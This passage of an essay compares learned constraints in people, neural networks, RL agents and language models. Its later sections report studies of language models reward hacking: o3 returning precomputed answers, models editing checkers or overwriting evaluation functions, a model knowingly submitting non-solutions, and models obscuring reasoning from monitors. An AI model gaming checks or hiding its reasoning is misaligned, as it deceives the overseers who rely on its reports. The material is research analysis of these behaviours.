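answer = sign(*g*ₘ · *w*ₘ · *x*ₘ + *g*꜀ · *w*꜀ · *x*꜀ + η)

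where η is a little random noise. Each input passes through a *weight*, *w*, and a *gate*, *g*, and training adjusts both. After every trial, the network changed them slightly to reduce

½ · (output − *y*)² + λ · (|*g*ₘ| + |*g*꜀|)

Here the output is the sum inside the brackets of the first formula, *y* is the correct answer (+1 or −1), and λ was 0.07. The second term is an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the absolute size of the gates. It pushes each gate towards zero unless its input helps to reduce errors. Löwe and colleagues added random noise to every change, and adjusted each network's motion input so that, before colour became informative, the network was about as accurate as one of the human participants.

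| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became informative | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

Larger networks, with a hidden layer of 48 units, showed the pattern less often. With an L1 penalty, 18.2% of them switched suddenly after a delay.

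### How a closed gate hides what a weight has learned

While colour was random, it did not reduce errors, so the penalty kept the colour gate near zero. But a network multiplies its colour input by both the gate and a colour weight, and nothing pushed the weight towards zero. Noise in the updates could therefore build up in the weight without affecting the answers. When colour became informative, the colour weights averaged 1.2 in size in the networks that would later switch, against 0.4 in the others. The colour gates of both groups were still about zero.

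Suppose a network has a colour weight of 1.2 and a gate of 0.01. The colour input had an average size of 0.22, so colour would add only 0.0026 to the output, far less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.05. If this network saw colour and no motion, it would follow the colour on about 52% of trials. If the gate were 0.7, the average final value in the switching networks, colour would add 0.18 and decide nearly every answer.

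The rule for changing the gate explains why some networks opened it and others did not. Leaving out the noise, the change after each trial is

Δ*g*꜀ = α · *x*꜀ · *w*꜀ · (*y* − output) − α · λ · sign(*g*꜀)

where α is the step size. Once colour is informative, the first term pushes the gate open in proportion to the weight, and the second pushes it shut with constant force. With a weight of 1.2, the gate opens further whenever the output falls short of the correct answer by more than 0.27. With a weight of 0.4, the shortfall has to exceed 0.80. The weight in turn changes in proportion to the gate, so as soon as the gate opens a little, each makes the other grow faster. A gradual rule can thus produce a sudden change in behaviour.

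Löwe and colleagues tested this explanation by giving 99 new networks the larger weights, without touching the gates, just as colour became informative. The share that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, no network switched suddenly, and a stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. It is harder to reconcile the explanation with the finding that the total noise each network received did not differ between those that switched and those that did not. Perhaps the totals cancel out when averaged over networks, because noise can make a weight useful by pushing it in either direction.

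### The gate as a held constraint

The closed gate meets the definition of a held constraint, and opening the gate relaxes that constraint. The closed gate is a state of the network that training can change, and it makes the network less likely to answer based on colour than the same network would be with the gate open.

Removing the penalty is a rough version of the removal test. Networks without it, and networks with an L2 penalty (on the square of each gate), showed neither the variable delays nor the split between networks that switched and those that did not. As a group, they began to use colour sooner and did better on the task. An L2 penalty weakens as a gate approaches zero, so it barely restrains a gate that is just starting to open. These networks could still improve abruptly, so sudden improvement alone is again poor evidence of a constraint.

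The relaxation did not need a run of failures. Löwe and colleagues point out that their networks switch without any rise in errors beforehand. In a further experiment, they gave 61 people instructions instead of trial-by-trial feedback, and a substantial number still switched suddenly. Knoblich and colleagues expect persistent failure to weaken a constraint, but here a better option was enough.

The gate had learned to exclude colour because colour had been useless so far, but after hundreds of trials colour became useful. The exclusion did not reflect what any designer wanted, and the gate would have excluded any other input that was equally uninformative.

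But suppose the researchers had wanted a motion detector. Answering by colour would then be specification gaming. The closed gate would have kept the network from using this loophole for a while, and opening it would have relaxed a constraint that coincided with the designers' assumption. So a blind optimizer can acquire a constraint that matches the designer's assumption from its own history of rewards or errors, provided that the loophole does not improve its results at first. The match would be a coincidence, however, because the network would behave as if colour were ruled out only until using colour began to improve its results.

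This makes an order effect likely. If colour had been informative from the start, nothing would have driven the gate to close, and the network would probably have used colour early on. The search has no time to acquire a constraint against a loophole that is open from the first trial, such as the one Sims's creatures found.

### Limits of the likeness

Löwe and colleagues set out to explain sudden behaviour, not the feeling of insight, and say that such networks lack the self-awareness that an "aha" experience requires. They describe the model as conceptual rather than biologically realistic, and leave open whether it scales up or applies to other ways of restraining a network.

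They also acknowledge that their task differs from most insight problems. Someone working on a matchstick problem knows that a solution exists and gets stuck looking for it. The people watching the dots had a method that worked fairly well and no reason to look for another. Löwe and colleagues treat the delay as analogous to an impasse because people are blind to the better method during it. The delay and an impasse may still have different causes, since a person can fail to notice something without having run out of ideas.

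The close numerical match between people and networks partly reflects how Löwe and colleagues set up the networks. They chose the step size so that the networks would learn about as fast as people, and the number of networks that switch depends on the strength of the penalty, which they set arbitrarily. The networks that switched were also no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched. The study therefore shows that a gradual learner can hold a constraint and relax it suddenly, but not that people do it the same way.

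### Early habits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents can acquire obstacles from their first experiences. Many agents store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent can learn so much from its earliest experience that it fails to learn from later experience. In an extreme test, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. The agent had not recovered after nearly a million more steps.

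Another of their experiments comes close to an ideal removal test. An agent that updated its networks nine times per step was performing badly. Nikishin and colleagues gave all its recorded experience to a new agent of the same design with randomly initialized networks, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The old agent already had the experience it needed, but the state of its networks kept it from using it.

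As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting part of the agent's networks to random values while keeping the replay buffer. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, resets raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance. Resets brought no major benefit on a running task that the agent had already mastered.

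It is less clear what the resets remove. Nikishin and colleagues compare the bias to a guitarist's bad habit of returning to an awkward fingering. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a rival explanation from 2024, in which the agent's estimates of future reward grow out of control early in training. They trained agents on three tasks and added random errors to what the agents observed. On the four-legged running task, which Nikishin and colleagues had also used, large errors made an ordinary agent's estimates rise dramatically, and training did not recover. The estimates did not rise comparably on a humanoid walking task. Resets improved final performance on both tasks, except on the walking task when the errors were largest. They did not help on the third task, which was easier.

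Researchers now call a network's declining ability to learn new things *plasticity loss*, and *AltNet* (2025) describes its precise cause as unknown. The cause matters here because a habit works like a constraint, favouring some actions over others, whereas runaway estimates disrupt learning in general, which is more like fatigue than an assumption. The primacy bias is good evidence that agents acquire obstacles, but not that those obstacles are as specific as a closed colour gate.

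Even an agent that is rewarded for exploring can get stuck. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), an agent in a U-shaped maze had no goal except to seek out what it was still uncertain about. During training, more and more units in its network became inactive, and eventually it stopped making progress. When the researchers periodically moved the network's weights partway back towards random values, the agent kept exploring.

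### A narrowing range of actions

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) traces much of the problem to a single number, σ, which can collapse during training. In the robots studied, the policy computes an average movement for the situation, then draws the actual movement at random from a bell curve around it. The width of that curve is σ, which determines how far the robot's movements tend to stray from the average.

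A small σ can strongly suppress unfamiliar movements. Suppose a robot needs a movement that differs from its usual one by one unit in a particular direction. About 16% of its attempts go at least that far when σ is 1, but only one in 32,000 does when σ has shrunk to 0.25, a suppression of about 12 bits.

Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated arm with seven joints to move its hand to a target. They then locked the base joint, so the arm's usual movements no longer worked, and continued training. Policies with σ, the spread of movements around the average, reset to its starting value of 1 solved the changed task within 100 rounds of training, well before those that kept a smaller σ. On a real arm, the policy with the reset averaged a score of 0.045 over 50 targets, while three others scored between −0.013 and −0.009. Resetting σ is a more precise intervention than resetting layers, because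 the network that computes the average movement keeps everything it has learned.

However, the reset might have worked for another reason. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the slope that guides each update grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which can make learning unstable. They tried to separate the two effects using a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose slipperiness changed every two million steps. The performance of ordinary agents eventually collapsed. Making smaller updates as σ shrank prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed only slightly above 2,000, while agents whose σ stayed larger reached about 4,000. So the range of actions an agent tries seems to matter apart from its effect on stability.

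A collapsed σ is therefore a good candidate for a held constraint, although a very general one, because it suppresses any movement that differs much from the current habit, whether or not the designers want that movement. Before the joint locked, the designers wanted the arm's narrow habits, which would probably also have kept it from finding a loophole that required an unusual movement. Widening σ again helps the arm adapt to a locked joint, but it would also make such a loophole easier to find.

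## Language models that inherit human assumptions

Most of the agents described so far began training with random parameters, so any habits they had came from their own results. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Reinforcement learning then starts its search from that trained model, so the search initially favours what people would do, as it did with AlphaGo's human-trained policy network. The claim that a blind optimizer holds no counterpart of the designer's assumption is therefore much weaker for language models.

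Nearly all published sorting code sorts, so a language model that imitates it will seldom write a sorting function that just returns an empty list, the loophole GenProg found. This requires no explicit rule against the empty list. The loophole's low probability is a state of the network that more training can change, so it may well count as a held constraint. But people have also written a good deal about cheating on tests, and a model that learns from all of this text inherits the loophole along with the assumption that a sorting function should sort.

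### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training and r(y) is the reward for response y, training maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the direction that Chang and colleagues used for simulated drivers, and β sets its weight. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that this penalty becomes large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the starting model put little. The policy that does best under this objective is

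π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the starting model tilted towards responses that earn high rewards.

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the starting model produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses. The best policy uses the exploit 1.5% of the time when β is 0.2 and 69% of the time when β is 0.1. A modest change in the penalty can therefore determine whether an unusual candidate stays rare or becomes the most common response.

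The result is different if an honest solution earns the same reward as the exploit. If the honest solution starts out 1,000 times as common, it stays 1,000 times as common for any value of β. In the Lego task, training with this penalty would have favored stacking the brick over flipping it if the robot arm had started by imitating people.

A response with zero probability under π₀ can never gain any, so it is an excluded candidate. Language models normally give every response some probability, but it may be so small that no training run ever samples the response. Rewarding exploration doesn't necessarily help. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that, under this penalty, one standard exploration bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged, so it doesn't make neglected responses any more likely.

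The penalty is fixed for the length of a run, so, like Sims's mutation settings, it is not a held constraint. Some developers leave it out. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason, drops it on the grounds that such a model can move a long way from its starting point anyway. Without the penalty, the starting probabilities still determine what the model tries first, but training no longer pulls the model back toward them.

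### Fixation on familiar puzzles

If language models inherit human habits, some of those habits should hinder them, as seeing a box as a container hinders people in Duncker's candle problem. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, looked for this by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

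Nine models answered every question ten times. A hundred people each answered six questions, three of each kind.

| Solver | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models supplied a clever reinterpretation that the question didn't need. People, by contrast, often took genuine riddles too literally. So the models' habit of looking for tricks hides the right answer from them. Someone who judged them on the original riddles alone would conclude that they were unusually good at giving up assumptions.

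Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This resembles the removal test, since weaker recall went with more right answers only on the altered riddles, but nobody removed anything and the link is only a correlation. The models seem to be constrained by what they remember, unlike five-year-olds, who can know what a stick is for and still use it for something else.

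The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the altered questions are strange, such as what to call a fly that has wings, and a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this suspicion may be rational, but say it still means the models respond to a question's form. The models also had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used an extended reasoning mode, while people had unlimited time. The test may therefore have measured the models' first ideas more than the answers they would give after further reasoning.

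Newer models don't reliably avoid the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably prevent it either. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and finds that models sometimes return the answer to the original. One model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote that 100 minus 1 is 20, the answer to the original problem. Such errors were rarer on recent benchmarks, whose problems the models are less likely to have seen in training.

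The most recent of these results is from *AhaPro* (November 2026), which gave two models another try at rebuses they had answered wrongly. Rebuses are puzzles in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. When their earlier work was apparently still in view, the models kept the wrong answer in 57% and 48% of cases, compared with 25% and 9% when it was not. Without the earlier work, the first model's new guesses included the right answer in 16 of 60 puzzles, up from eight, while the second model's included it in nine of 44 either way. Giving up the wrong idea was not enough to find the right one, as was also true of people attempting the nine-dot problem.

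### Whether training finds solutions or amplifies them

Reinforcement learning could in principle take a model well beyond the habits it starts with. Researchers have argued at length about how far it does so, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did much to start that argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries.

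The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points with 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 questions that the starting model had solved.

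Training can raise a model's average success on a single try while lowering it over many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Its average success on a single try rises from 5.5% to 45%. But in 256 tries, the starting model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model has a 2.5% chance. Training has made the right answer to B a hundred times rarer, or 6.6 bits of suppression if nothing else about the model has changed. On this account, reinforcement learning can create constraints of its own, much as a collapsing σ does in a robot.

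Several later results agree, at least in part. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its success on one try by 2.1 points but lowered its success in 64 tries (pass@64) from 0.667 to 0.633. Those fractions would fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the loss may be a single problem. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a much smaller model through 13 stages of training. Its success on one try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a simple probe of its internal activity got no better at detecting mistakes in reasoning. They conclude that training only makes the model quicker to use its best existing ideas. Yet its success in 256 tries also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so in this case training did not narrow what the model could do.

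The replies to Yue and colleagues point to conditions under which the range widens:

- In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a model with a trillion parameters improved at pass@1024 early in training and then levelled off, while its success on one try kept climbing.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning widens the range when it comes straight after pretraining. It doesn't when the model has first studied worked solutions to the same questions.
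- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the starting model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, though other problems dropped out of reach.

The last result is not quite decisive. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 tries, so the model could probably solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that, without outside help, this kind of training can only reweight what the starting model already contains. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that training mostly sharpens existing skills but may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the model can do.

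Training cannot reinforce a success it never samples, but it can make one step of a long solution more common until the whole sequence turns up. This happened in hide-and-seek, where practice with ramps led agents to box surfing. At that point, "amplifying" and "discovering" describe the same process. Much of the evidence comes from fairly small models and short training runs, so we can infer little from it about what the largest models could find.

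### Exploits that start out rare

An exploit earns the same reward as a real solution, so the same question applies to it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can also edit the file that states the problem or the one that checks the answer, and the reward depends only on whether the check passes. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the arithmetic.

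The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. These models still started reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero, but several began using the exploit within 100 steps, and one eventually used it more than 96% of the time. One model with eight billion parameters never adopted the exploit.

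The examples showed models how to cheat as well as making them more inclined to. A model that had seen them overrode the check, while a model that had learned to cheat by reinforcement alone changed the target number to one it could reach. The examples made one answer more likely without weakening any habit, like the slip of paper with the padlock's code on it. For the models that saw them, it is simpler to say that training amplified a rare habit.

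Amplification can also look like a sudden change of mind. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.1. If the exploit starts in one response in 1,000, it takes about 24 steps to reach 1% of responses, 72 to reach half and 121 to reach 99%. Someone who checks only occasionally could see almost no exploits at one check and mostly exploits at the next. Starting at 1% would move the halfway point only from step 72 to step 48, while raising the multiplier to 1.21 would move it to step 36.

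That may be why a model's starting rate of exploits is a poor guide to how soon they take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted when exploits reached half of the attempts. Some models that started with a higher rate of exploits took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate all affected the timing, and a better order nearly doubled the time before exploits took over. These results can be explained without assuming that the models started with a constraint that later weakened.

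Transfer distinguishes the two accounts better. If training amplifies one rewarded trick, only that trick and close relatives should become more common. If it relaxes an assumption, such as the assumption that tests should be left alone, then other exploits that violate the assumption should also become more common, even if training never rewarded them. The results fall in between. In the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, reasoning training, which consisted largely of mathematics and coding problems, raised the rate of exploits by an average of 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the rise occurred because the models without that training often could not get far enough in the harder tasks to reach the loophole.

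Something like a relaxed constraint also appears without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Three of the five models eventually used it, often after several games that included losses, and then almost always used it again. Knoblich and colleagues would expect both the failures and the persistence. But a player who remembers where the answer is no longer needs to search, and the same problem arose with the Hamburg students who had heard the solution to a type C problem. Giving the models a second puzzle with a different loophole would be a better test.

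### Rules that a model states and then breaks

Both accounts assume that an exploit becomes more likely because it has grown stronger in the model or an assumption against it has grown weaker. Some recent cases fit neither account, because the model can still classify the exploit as wrong.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. The model's code instead looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

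METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, which had no general knowledge of races and could not have known it was gaming one. People who did METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. However, people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

On another task, METR added different instructions and ran o3 20 times with each (results reproduced in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). With the original wording, o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, asking it not to "reward hack" gave 70%, and asking it to use only methods the designer had probably intended gave 95%. With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be chance, but the instructions clearly did not stop o3 from planning exploits.

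This is an overridden constraint, a third case distinct from a relaxed constraint and from one the searcher never held. Like the house guest who tries a code beginning with zero despite the alarm, o3 still represents the rule as applying but breaks it.

A sceptic could say that o3's answer shows only that it can recognise a violation when someone asks about it afterwards. Results from during training help with this. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on a set of tests with known loopholes and kept a complete set aside to measure real success. They show how its reasoning about one sorting problem changed:

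1. At step 20, it sorted the list.
2. At step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and treated this as a correct solution.
3. At step 80, it did the same but wrote that it was unsure whether this counted.
4. At step 140, it wrote that this did not solve the problem, that the tests would accept it, and that it would submit it.

If training had relaxed the assumption that a solution must sort the list, we would expect signs of that assumption to fade as the exploit spread. In this example, they became clearer. The model was mistaken at step 40, but by step 140 it was overriding a requirement it could state. This is only one problem, but questions about fixed solutions showed a similar order overall. The model's ability to judge correctness rose first, then its ability to predict what the tests would accept, then its reasoning about exploits, all before exploits became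 frequent.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in standard coding problems to contradict the written description, so that a program could pass only by violating the description. They told models to follow the description. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of one set of tasks built from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter problems with the same kind of change.

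In one experiment, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. If we treat the strict instruction as the suppressing state, that is 6.5 bits of suppression. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%, or about 1.4 bits. So a rule can suppress exploits strongly in one model and only weakly in another, even when both can read it.

The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* forbade cheating and also told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. That alternative may explain why the prompt worked when METR found that asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. When Zhong and colleagues let models hand a problem to a person in the larger software tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Failure, which Knoblich and colleagues say relaxes a person's constraints,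 had a smaller effect on the models. Letting them try again after a failed submission raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

A language model's exploit may be better described as relaxing a constraint than as overriding it if the model has convinced itself that the task allows the shortcut. On some of METR's tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcut was what the user wanted. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of exploits came with a written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

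### What a model represents as permitted

If an exploit can be an override, what a model learns from it should depend on whether it had permission. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this to reduce gaming without correcting the reward. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers prompts that discourage the misbehaviour.
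2. The researchers replace those prompts with more permissive ones, leaving the answers as they are.
3. The model trains on the answers as if it had given them in response to the permissive prompts.

The swap could matter because REINFORCE raises the probability of an answer *given the prompt*. Under ordinary training, rewarding an exploit makes the model more likely to use it when the prompt forbids it, whereas after the swap, the same reward makes the model more likely to use it when the prompt permits it. An agent with no representation of what the prompt allows would learn the same thing either way. Recontextualization reduced gaming in four settings, including one where models could overwrite the function that evaluated them, so these models evidently did represent the difference.

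The trained models resisted misbehaviour even when a prompt permitted it, probably because most of the answers they trained on were honest. Suppose a model games 5% of tasks under a discouraging prompt and 40% under a permissive one. After the swap, it trains on permissive prompts paired with the answers it gave under the discouraging prompt. Since 95% of those answers are honest, training lowers the 40% rate.

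Anthropic found a related remedy in its November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to game their coding tasks also became much more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced this effect, although nobody fully understands why. One explanation is that a model learns something general about instructions when it cheats against them, but not when it cheats with permission. Sims had to change the test because nothing in his program represented a rule, whereas developers of a language model can also change what it learns about the rule.

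### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Much of the evidence for overriding comes from what models write, which is an imperfect record of what they represent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mention loopholes more often after reasoning training, but could not tell whether the models considered loopholes more often or only wrote about them more. *AhaPro* examined apparent "aha" moments, in which a model writes that it has seen the problem differently. Only 21% of these moments in English reasoning, and 48% in Chinese, involved any substantive change in how the model approached the puzzle.

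Rogero reports that when the training signal includes a monitor of a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to obscure that reasoning while it continues to game the task.

It is therefore better to change what a model represents and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on invented documents in which the reverse is true. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

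| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could still keep promises, and it kept 91% of them in one condition, but it had become more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward. This is evidence against a simple relaxed constraint, but it also complicates the claim that the model overrode one. If the model keeps promises only when it expects a reward for doing so, honesty may never have been a rule it followed for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that its reasoning often made the conflict explicit, so in those cases, at least, it represented what its developers wanted and did something else.

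Beigi and colleagues intervened more directly, by locating and removing directions in the model's internal activity that tracked its assessments of correctness, of what the tests would accept and of possible exploits. Removing all three together reduced exploits and left ordinary coding ability largely intact. This result doesn't show whether knowing that an exploit fails the task restrains the model, because the removal also took away the model's grasp of how to pass the tests. Removing only the assessment of correctness would test this, since exploits should become more common if that assessment only restrains the model.
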